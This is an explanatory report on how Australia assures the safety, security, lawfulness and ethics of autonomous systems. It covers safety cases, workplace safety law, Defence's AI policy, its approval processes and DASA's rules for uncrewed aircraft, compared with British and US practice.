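# Safety and assurance standards for autonomous systems in Australian defence and public safety

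## What does it mean to show that an autonomous system is safe, secure and ethical?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses among actions without a person directing each one. Australia's armed forces are buying and building such machines for the air, the sea and the land, and the country's police and emergency services use similar ones. Most of the vessels are still small, at 12 metres or less, and their main jobs are seabed survey, mine countermeasures and persistent surveillance, according to *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels* (Horne, Grimley and colleagues, 2024).

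Before an autonomous system enters service, an official has to decide that it is acceptable. Engineers call the grounds for that decision assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a required property. Defence divides assurance by domain. The Parliament of Australia's *Capability Assurance Mechanism* lists air, land and sea as the mature "worthiness" domains, each with its own authority. Civil regulators divide it along similar lines, so a drone, a boat and a truck with much the same software can face quite different requirements for evidence.

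### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation, the older and simpler idea, means that a machine carries out a predefined task in surroundings its designers could predict, as a welding arm does behind a fence. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of Australia's robotics roadmap, reserves "autonomous" for systems that work with full or partial independence under significant uncertainty. SAE, the American engineering society whose standard J3016 grades self-driving cars, avoids the word because it hides how far a vehicle depends on networks, maintenance and its user's commands.

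Artificial intelligence (AI) is a looser term for software that does things like recognising objects or planning routes. Some AI follows rules that engineers wrote, while learned components get their behaviour from training on data. AI and autonomy often go together, but either can exist without the other. A program that sorts photographs for an analyst uses AI but controls nothing, and a simple underwater glider can choose its own depth by following written rules, without AI.

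Suppose a Commonwealth (federal) agency wants a 4-kilogram survey drone to photograph an eroding riverbank beside a public walking track. The drone plans its own route, steers around trees and, if the battery runs low, uses a machine-learning component to pick a landing place from its camera images. One afternoon the battery runs low, and the software classes a strip of grass with two sunbathers on it as clear because its training images contained few people lying down. The drone lands there, with its camera, motors, battery and software all working as built.

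An autonomous system can behave dangerously even when no part has failed. Devitt and colleagues attribute this to several kinds of uncertainty: actions have unpredictable effects (a gust moves the drone), sensors show only part of the scene, and the machine lacks information about its environment. For this reason, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) calls for evidence about unsafe behaviour that results from the machine's own decisions, as well as evidence about technical failures. A manufacturer's reliability figures cover only the technical failures.

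### The working vocabulary

A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case a drone above a walking track. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. The severity is easy to estimate here. Ignoring air resistance, a 4-kilogram drone falling from 100 metres hits the ground at about 44 metres per second (160 km/h) with roughly 3,900 joules of energy, which could well kill someone. Most of the safety argument will therefore be about likelihood.

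Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, for example whether a drone touches down within two metres of the spot it selected. Validation checks whether the specification suits the job, for example whether "flat and free of obstacles" is a good enough rule for a riverbank where people lie on the grass. The drone with the sunbathers could pass verification and fail validation. According to the Parliament of Australia, Defence's process for buying equipment includes both, and the evidence may come from inspection, demonstration, analysis, and test and evaluation. Test and evaluation means planned trials and analysis that measure what a system does against its buyers' requirements.

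A standard is a published set of technical requirements or methods. It is usually voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding, whereas a regulation is binding from the start. Codes of practice fall between the two. Safe Work Australia (2016), the national policy body for workplace safety, explains that courts may treat a code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard, but a business may use another method, including a technical standard, if it protects people at least as well. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets stated requirements, so its value depends on those requirements. If none of them concerns people lying on grass, the certificate gives the agency no evidence that the system is safe around the sunbathers.

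### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

Rule-makers can write prescriptive or goal-based requirements. A prescriptive rule fixes the objective or the means, such as "carry two independent batteries". A goal-based rule fixes an outcome and leaves the method open, such as "loss of power must not endanger people on the ground; show how you achieve this". ONR, Britain's nuclear safety regulator, gives a fixed numerical limit on radiation dose as an example of prescription, and says goal-based duties rest on some test of reasonableness.

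Prescriptive rules are easy to check, and a manufacturer knows when it has met them, but they contain assumptions that may not hold for autonomous systems. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Application of Design Requirements to UAS* gives the example of rules for crewed aircraft that accept smell as one indirect way of detecting a fire on board, which doesn't work when nobody is there to smell it. Horne and colleagues reported in 2024 that every autonomous vessel under the civil law for domestic commercial vessels had needed exemptions, because that law assumes people on board.

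Goal-based rules handle new technology better, but the applicant must build an argument, often without knowing how much evidence will be enough, and the regulator needs staff who can judge it.

Most working regimes combine goals with prescribed solutions. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Introduction to the Defence Seaworthiness Program* (2025), each rule for classifying naval vessels has a mandatory part stating goals and performance requirements, a second part listing solutions that satisfy them (often existing standards), and a third part giving guidance. A builder may propose an alternative solution if the classification authority approves it. A year earlier, Horne and colleagues had called the same rules "prescriptive", which is more or less accurate for a builder who simply picks the listed solution.

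### A safety case for the survey drone

The usual way to show that a system meets a goal-based rule is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that a safety case continues from early development to decommissioning. Australia already relies on the method outside defence. The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) from NOPSEMA, the offshore petroleum regulator, sets out what operators have to show about major accidents in their safety cases.

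The top claim for the drone might be that it "is acceptably safe for photographing this riverbank by day, below 100 metres, in winds under 30 km/h." These limits are the drone's operating conditions, the circumstances in which it has been shown to work, so the safety case does not support flying it at night or in a gale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes constrained claims like this one from claims that assert safety without stating limits.

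The argument then breaks the top claim into smaller ones. The drone could hurt someone by leaving the survey area, landing on a person or falling out of the sky. If the agency has controlled each of these risks, the drone is acceptably safe.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside the survey area | Flight trials at the boundary, some with satellite positioning switched off | The boundary on the map is correct |
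| It lands only where there are no people | Landing trials with dummies standing, sitting and lying, in sun and shade | People at the river look enough like the dummies |
| A fall is unlikely to hit anyone | Failures per flight hour; counts of walkers on the track | This drone is as reliable as the fleet, and the track is no busier than on the day of the count |

Writing the case out this way exposes its weak points. The argument assumes that the three dangers are the only ones, which no number of successful flights can establish. The list is in fact incomplete, because a battery could catch fire while charging and burn someone nearby. The assumptions can also become outdated. When school holidays double the number of walkers, the third row cannot be relied on until somebody counts them again. The landing claim is the hardest to support because it relies on a learned component, which needs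 its own testing methods.

### How safe is safe enough?

In Australia, the starting point for deciding whether a system is "acceptably safe" is the federal *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (the latest compilation on the federal register in September 2026 was dated 1 July 2024). The Act binds the Commonwealth, with qualifications for national defence; state police and fire services come under corresponding state laws. Section 19 places the main duty on whoever conducts the "business or undertaking", here the agency, which owes it to its workers and to anyone else the work might endanger. Under section 17, the agency must eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable (SFARP) and minimise, to the same standard, any risks it cannot reasonably eliminate.

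Section 18 lists what to weigh:

- the likelihood of the hazard or risk
- the degree of harm
- what the duty-holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of controlling it
- whether suitable controls are available
- after all of these, the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Safe Work Australia's *The Meaning of 'Reasonably Practicable'* applies an objective standard, that of a reasonable person in the duty-holder's position. It says that an organisation that cannot afford a reasonable control should not carry out the activity. It also includes published scientific literature among the sources a duty-holder should consult. If researchers have shown that a type of person-detector used in an autonomous system misses people lying down, the agency probably ought to know it.

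A numerical risk target works differently, and some invented figures show how. Suppose the drone loses control once in 1,000 flight hours, that there are 50 people on each square kilometre below, and that a falling drone kills anyone within a patch of 10 square metres. The expected toll is

1/1,000 × 50/1,000,000 × 10 = 0.0000005 deaths per flight hour,

or one death in two million hours. If the agency's target were one in a million, it would have met the target with room to spare and could stop there.

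Under the SFARP duty, the agency should close the track during the flight, whatever the target, because doing so would take only two staff and some tape and would remove most of the exposure. Rail safety law uses the same test, and the national rail regulator's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (ONRSR, 2021) states explicitly that finding a risk to be small does not by itself remove the duty.

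Costlier measures are harder to judge. Suppose the track has to stay open and the agency considers a parachute that would prevent nine in ten of these deaths. Over a working life of 1,000 hours, the drone would be expected to cause 0.0005 deaths, so the parachute would avert 0.00045. At $5.0 million per statistical life, the 2020 estimate that ONRSR cites, the benefit is $2,250. A $2,000 parachute is clearly justified because it costs less than its benefit. A $9,000 parachute costs four times its benefit, and there is no fixed threshold for whether that is "grossly" disproportionate. ONRSR cites evidence given to a British inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones, but warns that a court might adopt neither. Where the figures are uncertain, ONRSR recommends adopting the measure unless there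 is a compelling case against it.

Numerical limits are still useful. ONRSR encourages operators to set an upper limit above which they will not accept a risk. This guards against accepting an activity that is still very dangerous after the operator has done everything practicable. Safe Work Australia advises that the operator may have to stop the activity in that case.

The agency still has this duty when it buys a certified product. Designers, manufacturers and importers also have duties under sections 22 to 24, including testing and passing on the conditions for safe use, but section 14 prevents anyone from transferring a duty to someone else.

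### Four claims that need separate proof

The Australian Department of Defence's *Regulation of Technical Integrity of Australian Defence Force Materiel* (2010, released 2025) defined technical integrity as an item's fitness for service, safety and compliance with environmental regulations. Defence has cancelled that instruction, but its current seaworthiness programme similarly combines achieving the operational effect with controlling risks to personnel, the public and the environment. The old definition does not mention security, ethics or the law governing how people use the equipment.

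Those need claims of their own. A safety case is one kind of assurance case. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), an assurance case is meant to justify a single top claim about a particular requirement, so the riverbank drone needs four assurance cases.

**Safety** is the claim in the table: the drone will not injure people by accident. Trials, failure records and hazard analysis support it.

**Security** means that an outsider cannot take over the drone, mislead it or steal its images. Failure rates are of little help here, because a satellite receiver that gives a false position by chance once in 10,000 hours will give one whenever an attacker transmits a convincing fake signal. The agency needs evidence from people who have tried to break in, and records of who can change the software.

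**Lawfulness** covers whether the agency has permission to fly and how it handles pictures of people in their gardens. The evidence is permits, legal advice and flight logs. Flying without incident does not show that the agency had permission to fly. For a weapon, lawfulness also includes an Article 36 review, the legal examination of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires.

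**Ethical acceptability** does not follow from the other three claims. Suppose people with nowhere else to live are camping on the riverbank, and the agency passes its pictures to police, who clear the camp. Many would object even if this were safe, secure and lawful. The relevant evidence concerns purpose, consultation and who answers for the decision, and there is no agreed threshold it must meet. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) adds a difficulty specific to autonomous systems, namely that their decisions may not meet people's ethical expectations.

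Supporting one claim can also weaken another. A radio command that forces the drone to land improves safety but gives attackers another feature to target. A software patch that closes a security hole may change the program tested in the flight trials, in which case the safety evidence no longer applies to the updated drone.

### Who is at risk

Operators include everyone who launches, retrieves, repairs or charges the machine. They can have training and protective equipment, but bystanders usually have neither and have not agreed to the risk. For uncrewed aircraft, DASA takes safe flight to mean protecting other airspace users, people on the ground and critical infrastructure.

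When an autonomous system is armed, the people whose safety is at stake also include those in the area of attack, such as civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Any injury to an operator or bystander is a system failure, but a weapon is meant to harm some of the people in the area of attack. A safety case that covers only operators and bystanders therefore cannot show that the weapon will attack only legitimate targets. For example, an armed drone could stay within its boundary and land safely on every flight but still attack a civilian.

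## Who approves an autonomous system in Australian Defence, and under what policy?

The government approves the purchase of an autonomous system for Australian Defence. A safety authority for air, sea or land decides whether people may operate it and within what limits, and the head of the service that will use it accepts it into service. Since March 2026, the Defence officials involved have also had to follow a department-wide policy on AI, which gives them extra duties but does not add another approval.

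### The AI policy

The policy is the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (copyright 2025, released March 2026). It applies to the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency, and covers both office software and weapons from research to decommissioning. The Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber and signals intelligence agency, follows its own framework.

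Defence adopted the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It is debatable whether an autonomous machine that only follows written rules, like the simple underwater glider, infers anything. Such a machine might fall outside the AI policy but still need a safety approval.

The first of the policy's three obligations is to comply with Australian and international law. For AI in a weapon, staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when an Article 36 review is necessary.

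The second obligation is to follow five "values-based principles":

- **Accountable:** staff use informed judgement and care, and Defence can attribute every outcome to an identifiable official.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** the design lets people detect, correct and reduce unintended bias and harm that they could reasonably have anticipated.
- **Explainable:** people can trace how inputs relate to outputs, and can interact meaningfully with the machine.
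- **Human-centric:** officials consider the planned, likely and potential effects on everyone involved.
- **Reliable and secure:** the technology performs reliably in well-defined uses, resists interference and has provisions for failure.

None of the five comes with a measure or a pass mark.

The third obligation is proportionate control, which means riskier uses need stronger precautions, including test and evaluation, training, reporting and reviews after incidents. Each system also needs a suitable "control model", a description of how people direct it. In one model a person approves each action, in another a person supervises and can step in, and in a third machines work mostly with other machines.

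The Accountable Officer does most of the work of applying these requirements. This is the identifiable official accountable for a capability at its current stage, such as acquisition or introduction into service. The officer chooses the control model, makes sure that users are adequately trained, and documents and accepts the remaining risks. When the capability moves to its next stage, a new officer takes over. The outgoing officer must first tell the new one about the known risks, limitations and controls, and Defence must document the transfer. Officials remain accountable for their earlier decisions, and delegating authority does not reduce their accountability.

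The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is the department's hub for AI. Its functions include developing ways to monitor compliance with the policy, but also accelerating Defence's use of AI. The policy gives it no explicit power to approve or stop a system. Parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and other outside bodies mostly examine what Defence has already done.

### One boat, from proposal to service

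Suppose the Navy needs a seven-metre uncrewed boat that tows a sonar through harbour approaches to look for mines and selects, without an operator, which objects to scan again. A machine-learning component sorts the sonar images into mines, rocks and rubbish. A British company already sells a boat like this.

Before July 2026, the Chief of Navy would have led the project as its "Capability Manager". The Australian Department of Defence's *Rebuilding Defence Capability* (2026) abolished that role and divided its work among three others. The **Capability Sponsor**, now the Vice Chief of the Defence Force for all fighting equipment, is responsible for a project until the government approves it. The **Lead Delivery Agency**, which for the boat is the Defence Delivery Group, buys the equipment and brings it to acceptance. The Group becomes a separate agency on 1 July 2027. The **Capability Operator**,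 here the Navy, accepts the boat, introduces it into service and uses it.

The project first enters the Integrated Investment Program, the government's funded plan for future equipment. A team from the three organisations forms no more than six months before Gate Zero, the first formal check. The Vice Chief then assesses whether the proposal is the minimum that would do the job, and whether an existing military or commercial product would be good enough. Sponsors must justify anything beyond the off-the-shelf version, so the British boat starts with an advantage over a new Australian design.

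Gates 1 and 2 are internal checks before the government considers the project at First Pass and Second Pass. All three organisations sign the same agreement on requirements and acquisition at each decision point. The National Armaments Director, who leads the delivery organisation, also gives ministers independent advice on whether the project is feasible.

After Second Pass, the delivery organisation takes over the team, buys the boats and manages acceptance trials with the supplier. It must sign a sustainment agreement with the Navy before the boats enter service.

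The Vice Chief must make speed an explicit test at every gate. The other published tests cover matters such as strategic need, cost and feasibility, but none covers compliance with the AI policy. That policy still applies throughout, but the published gates would not stop the boat from reaching Second Pass before anyone had chosen a control model or written down what the sonar classifier gets wrong.

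The two sets of rules also use the title "Accountable Officer" differently. The AI policy describes one official for each stage, who answers for what the AI does. The capability reforms sometimes name two, and give them responsibilities for requirements, money and upkeep:

| Stage | Accountable Officer under the capability reforms | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Secretary and Chief of the Defence Force, who delegate to the Vice Chief | Requirements |
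| Approval | National Armaments Director | Cost, schedule and scope |
| Acquisition | National Armaments Director | Delivery as approved |
| In service | National Armaments Director | Sustainment and disposal |
| In service | Capability Operator | Sustainment priorities |

Suppose that two years into service the supplier retrains the classifier, and the new version misses a type of mine that the old one caught. The delivery organisation provides the update as part of sustainment, but the Navy asked for it and is using the boat. Defence's published rules don't make clear which of them is the Accountable Officer under the AI policy. The policy's examples don't help much, since the first is "capability managers", a role Defence abolished a few months later. A project team could solve this by naming one official as the Accountable Officer in the sustainment agreement.

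### The safety authorities and their independence

The boat also needs a finding from the seaworthiness authorities, as an aircraft does from the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) and a ground vehicle does from the land authority. These authorities matter when the project team first wants to run a prototype near other people, and again before the system enters service. DASA, for instance, can give an uncertified uncrewed aircraft an operating permit that limits where and how it flies.

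These authorities belong to Defence but are separate from the unit that wants the machine. The Chief of Air Force has held the office of Defence Aviation Authority, under which DASA works, and the Chief of Navy has held the corresponding office for seaworthiness. Both officers also lead the services that operate most of the aircraft and vessels. A squadron commander can't approve the squadron's own drone, but the commander and the regulator answer to the same superior, who may want the drone in service quickly.

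The July 2026 reforms improve this somewhat. The Vice Chief now proposes new equipment, so a service chief no longer sponsors a project and then heads the authority that judges its safety. The service chief still accepts the equipment and is accountable for having forces ready.

### How workplace safety law applies

The *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* allows Comcare, the federal workplace regulator, to investigate Defence from outside the department and bring a case against it. The Act counts ADF members as workers, so the SFARP duty covers the sailors who launch the minehunting boat. It also covers kayakers who might encounter the boat.

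Under the defence exception in section 12D, nothing in the Act requires or permits a person to act, or refrain from acting, if doing so would prejudice, or could reasonably be expected to prejudice, Australia's defence. The Chief of the Defence Force may also declare in writing, with ministerial approval, that particular provisions do not apply to a specified activity or to specified members, or that they apply in a modified form. In doing so, the Chief must take into account the need to promote the Act's aims as far as Australia's defence allows. Section 12C contains similar provisions for national security.

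Defence therefore has no blanket exemption. In a peacetime trial off Queensland, the Navy, like any other duty-holder, would need to keep kayakers away from the boat or show why that was not reasonably practicable. If sailors had to clear a port under attack, section 12D could excuse the Navy from taking precautions that would delay them.

The hard cases lie between these two. For example, an official might argue that another six months of safety trials would harm Australia's defence because the Navy needs the boats now. The words "could reasonably be expected" require grounds that someone else can examine, so a general appeal to urgency should not be enough. The exception covers only duties under this Act, so the law of war and the AI policy still apply.

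### Who does the testing?

The government lists seven industrial capabilities that it wants Australian companies to maintain for Defence, and the seventh is test and evaluation, certification and systems assurance. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Detailed Sovereign Defence Industrial Priorities* (2026), the Commonwealth remains responsible for certification and assurance. A company may run trials and supply data, but a government official makes the finding.

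The department acknowledges, though, that its knowledge and experience are "not sufficient" for the testing it needs, and that it may be unable to develop or keep some specialist skills. It says demand for testing is growing because of the number and complexity of the systems it is buying, and because some of the technologies, including autonomy and AI, are new to it. Its remedies include a training programme for government testers, delivered by industry.

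This makes it harder to certify systems well. If the minehunting boat's builder runs most of the trials, and the Navy has few people who understand sonar classifiers, the certifying official may have to accept the builder's reading of the results. Independent specialists would help, and the department wants some from industry, but Australia is a small market and the same firms may also be bidding to supply equipment.

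The department also says that Defence and industry must move toward "adaptive assurance" where sequential testing processes "are no longer adequate". In the traditional sequence, developers test a design, the buyer checks the finished product against the contract, and users try it in realistic conditions. That works when the product stays the same afterwards. If the supplier retrains the boat's classifier every three months, testers must repeat the sequence each time, or their results will apply to a version no longer in use.

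The department does not define the term in detail. The surrounding text suggests it means earlier and more frequent testing, greater use of simulation and continued collection of evidence in service. The text also requires Defence to review novel test methods and certify them as valid and reliable, and modellers to declare their assumptions, the range over which a model is valid and their confidence in it. Simulation cannot completely replace physical trials.

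It remains unclear how much an approved system may change before it needs approval again. The Australian Government has acknowledged to the United Nations that AI poses new challenges for test, evaluation and certification.

### Criticism of the policy

Zena Assaad, an engineering academic at the Australian National University, and Netta Goussac, who works on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in The Conversation shortly after the policy appeared that it draws on the policies of Australia's closest allies but "reads more like a statement of intent" (Assaad and Goussac 2026, *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*). They saw putting it into practice as the challenge.

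The policy's text supports them. Defence tells officials to match controls to risk but gives them no scale for rating it. It does not specify which risks need a more senior official's approval, what evidence a project must have before it proceeds, or when existing systems must comply. Two project teams could read the policy carefully and still test the same boat to very different extents.

Defence's policy is short, which is normal for a top-level policy in a large organisation because the documents beneath it set out the procedure. Few of those documents have appeared. In April 2026 the Australian Department of Defence listed only the policy as a resource on its public AI governance page. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, later reported that the ADF was still reviewing the doctrine that would turn the principles into an operational standard. The article called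 the policy "the right policy", but asked what standard a soldier must meet when an ally's software recommends a target and there are only seconds to decide.

Defence does not appear to have answered Assaad and Goussac directly. In *From hardware to algorithms*, an August podcast presented by Veñegas (2026), its chief data officer and an AI strategist discussed how commanders remain accountable as autonomy changes decision-making. In November Chris Crozier, who had been the department's chief AI officer for about 12 weeks, told a parliamentary committee that Defence had seen an "absolute acceleration" in its adoption of AI (iTnews, *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption*). Crozier described his job as ensuring coherence and said that he and others had interviewed more than 60 people who were applying AI across the department. This work may make practice more consistent.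 However, the iTnews account mentions no new guidance on approvals, so adoption may be moving faster than the rules for it.

Another critic fears that the policy will keep useful systems out of the force. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* concerns electronic-warfare equipment that learns from the signals around it instead of matching them to a stored library. The author has a commercial interest because his company works on this technology, but he has a point. A principle of reliability in "well-defined use cases" is hard to apply to equipment meant to handle signals nobody has defined. More detailed guidance on how developers can qualify could help here too.

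### How Britain and the United States do it

Britain's equivalent is the UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised a review at least every two years, so a revision may be close. The directive separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and provides much of the procedure missing from the Australian policy.

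British project teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact, after allowing for the controls in place. The rating determines who approves the use. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation concerned, such as the Navy; major ones go to a defence-wide committee; and the most serious go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The decision on an unarmed minehunting boat would probably stay with the Navy. If the Navy added a gun that the software could aim, the boat would fall into a category that merits "special attention".

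Each major organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. The ministry requires staff to halt development or use when ethical risks become unacceptable. It also forbids them to adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk, a rule with no equivalent in the Australian policy.

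The UK Ministry of Defence's cover note to JSP 936 called the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Each part of UK defence has since nominated its senior officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). A practitioner's handbook followed in 2026. Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that it includes templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and a step-by-step guide to assurance, but that the legal and ethical material was still unfinished.

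Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and found eight areas of practical difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Britain published its principles in 2022, the directive two years later and a handbook two years after that. Australia's lack of detail after nine months is less surprising on that timescale, although Australia can borrow from the British documents.

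The United States has a narrower policy with stricter approval requirements. Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, covers only autonomy in weapons, so it would not apply to the unarmed boat. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action generally needs approval from a group of senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Some types are exempt from this review, including human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. The department's second most senior official can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

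On other military AI, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical AI targeting programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software. There was extensive guidance on responsible AI, but the process did not turn it into mandatory planning documents or review gates, so the study rated the coverage of human oversight as only partial. Australia's new gates have the same weakness. A fairly easy fix could be to require the joint agreement that all three organisations sign at each decision point to include the risk rating, control model and known limitations.

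### Does an ally's approval count in Australia?

If the British builder offers the Navy two years of trial results and a UK Ministry of Defence statement that the boat meets JSP 936, Australian officials can use both as evidence, but neither is an Australian approval. The Commonwealth remains responsible for certification, the AI policy requires an accountable Australian official, and the Navy keeps its own duties under workplace law.

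A classifier trained to find mines in the cold, murky water of the North Sea may do badly over a coral reef, where the seabed is full of hard, rounded shapes. So the Navy could learn a good deal from the British results about the boat's hull, engine and radio links, but much less about its mine detection.

Aviation has the most developed way of handling this. DASA formally recognises some foreign airworthiness authorities and can rely on their findings, but it must consider whether the Australian aircraft's configuration, role and operating environment match those the foreign authority assessed. The same three comparisons would suit the boat. It might have an identical role in a quite different environment, and its configuration would change with every software update.

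AUKUS, the partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has not removed the need for these checks. Its second pillar covers advanced technologies, including AI and autonomy, and the Australian Department of Defence lists the three countries' different testing and certification requirements as one of the challenges. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, add differences in law and the question of who is responsible when a system crosses national boundaries. Britain does not automatically accept other countries' approvals either. Under JSP 936, its officials must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets UK policy, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes ethical and technical interoperability with partners as a "live discussion".

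The preference for off-the-shelf products at Gate Zero makes this more pressing, because much of the evidence for those products will come from overseas. The Navy would need the raw trial data, the software version that produced it, the conditions of each run and the failures, as well as the right to retrain the classifier on Australian sonar images. The Navy can get these most easily before it signs the contract, though export controls may restrict some of them even then. If the builder can't supply them, the Navy will have to repeat the trials in Australian waters or confine the boat to conditions like those of the British trials.

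## How does Defence approve an uncrewed aircraft?

Every Defence drone flight needs authority from the service or departmental group that operates the aircraft. Some flights also need approval from the Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), depending on the aircraft, the airspace and the people below. An Army unit can fly a 1-kilogram camera drone over its own range without telling DASA. An aircraft that regularly crosses cities needs a certified design and a certified operator, much as a crewed aircraft does.

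The rules are in DASR UAS, a part of the Defence Aviation Safety Regulation. A UAS, or uncrewed aircraft system, is the aircraft together with its control station, data links and operating personnel. DASR UAS covers outdoor flights by aircraft that Defence operates itself. If a contractor does Defence work with a drone that the civil regulator already oversees, most of the civil rules still apply.

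DASA replaced most of DASR UAS on 30 July 2026. Its *Notification of Change* (2026) allows 12 months for compliance, so the transition should end around July 2027. DASA does not plan to enforce the new rules in the meantime, according to its *Notice of Proposed Amendment for DASR Change Proposal 2024-003* (2025). On 20 August, DASA issued a second release outside its normal cycle, mainly about the reporting of safety occurrences.

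DASA's stated reasons for rewriting the rules changed. In October 2025 it concluded that Defence had "insufficient regulation" to manage the hazards of uncrewed aircraft. DASA's *Record of Change* (2026) instead explains that the old controls were not supporting the investment and speed that Defence needed. The final rules reflect both concerns by requiring more of the organisations that fly drones but letting them do more without asking DASA. They are also looser than the October draft in places. For example, the draft required a specialist testing unit to endorse certain test flights, but the final rules require only that the operator have suitable staff and processes.

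### The three categories

DASR UAS has three categories, Open, Specific and Certified, and the Specific category has two types. A unit can move the same aircraft between categories as its task changes, provided it meets all the conditions of the category it is using.

| Category | What it permits | DASA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Aircraft under 25 kg, below 400 feet (about 120 metres), within visual range | None before flight |
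| Specific, Type B | Flights that fit a published "standard scenario" | Receives a notification; some scenarios are only for organisations it has approved |
| Specific, Type A | Flights that fit no scenario | Assesses the operation and issues an operating permit |
| Certified | Flights over anyone, in any airspace for which the aircraft has the equipment | Certifies the design and the operator |

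In every category, the service chief or group head remains accountable for safety, even if DASA has approved the flight. The SFARP duty also applies throughout.

The rules in the Open category still depend on weight. Aircraft under 250 grams are the least restricted. Those from 250 grams to just under 2 kilograms must stay at least 30 metres from unsheltered members of the public, and those from 2 kilograms to just under 25 may fly only over ground or water that Defence controls. Each pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time.

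### Mission essential personnel and the general public

DASA allows more risk to people who take part in a flight than to people who know nothing about it. **Mission essential personnel** are directly involved in the flight and essential to it, such as the pilot and the launch crew. The **general public** means everyone who is neither involved nor reasonably informed.

The 2026 rules add a category called **informed personnel** for people who are not directly involved but have had reasonable notice. In the October 2025 version, DASA counted troops on an exercise as mission essential if they were needed for the task and knew about the flight and its hazards. Troops who only attended a briefing now count as informed personnel.

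This new group can include civilians, and DASA accepts sentries or signs as ways of informing people. In the Open category, the minimum distance is 30 metres from the public but 15 metres from informed personnel, so a sign beside a walking track might halve the distance. Because some walkers will not read the sign, a unit that relies on signs should probably be able to show that people notice them and have a convenient way to avoid the area.

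### Standard scenarios

A standard scenario is a set of conditions that DASA has worked out in advance. A unit that meets them all sends DASA a form and can start flying without waiting for approval. A unit that cannot meet every condition needs another scenario or a permit.

Any Defence organisation can use two of the scenarios:

- **Limited flights over ground that Defence does not control.** The aircraft may measure up to 1 metre and fly at up to 50 knots (93 km/h), over areas with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. An aircraft of 250 grams or less may fly over any area.
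- **Flights over ground or water that Defence controls.** The limits rise to 8 metres and 145 knots (269 km/h).

Four more are open only to an Approved UAS Organisation, a status that DASA introduced in the rewrite. To get it, a unit must show DASA that it has effective systems for airworthiness, flying supervision and safety management. These scenarios cover:

- flights by aircraft of up to 8 metres and 145 knots over ground that Defence does not control, within limits on population density
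- one pilot flying several small aircraft
- test flights and high-speed aircraft, with no limit on size or speed
- armed aircraft, inside an approved danger area on a range.

The earlier scenarios had weight limits of 0.1, 2 and 150 kg. DASA now uses speed and size, measured as wingspan, rotor diameter or the distance between rotor tips, because both help determine the "critical area". This is the area in which a crashing aircraft could kill someone standing on the ground.

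That is a sensible measure for people in the open, but weight matters for people indoors. According to DASA's guidance, aircraft under 25 kg generally cannot penetrate buildings at the scenario speeds. Two aircraft with 7-metre wings could meet the same size limit even if one weighed 40 kg and the other 300 kg, but the heavier one is much more likely to come through a roof. The unit would have to address that difference in its own risk assessment.

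A service can approve armed flights itself if they meet the conditions of the scenario for armed aircraft. Flights outside those conditions need a permit or certification. DASA is concerned with whether the weapon adds danger to other aircraft or to people and critical infrastructure below. Separate rules cover explosives, and DASR UAS does not cover the legality of attacking a target.

### The operating permit

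The operating permit (UASOP) is for uncertified aircraft whose flights don't fit a scenario. The organisation that will fly the aircraft applies for the permit and is responsible for the application, although the delivery organisation or a manufacturer may help prepare it.

The applicant first describes the aircraft's configuration, role and environment, including how many people it will fly near and for how long. The applicant then separately assesses the dangers of "deconfliction breakdown", which means losing a safe distance from other aircraft, and "unintended descent", which means leaving the flight path in a way that endangers people or critical infrastructure below.

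Next, the applicant proposes controls. Technical controls, such as a parachute, make a failure less likely or less harmful. Operational controls restrict flights, for example to daylight or a closed block of airspace. Systemic controls are standards for the organisations that design, build, maintain and operate the aircraft. The applicant also sets out the pilot's qualifications, or describes the system that will control the aircraft instead of a pilot.

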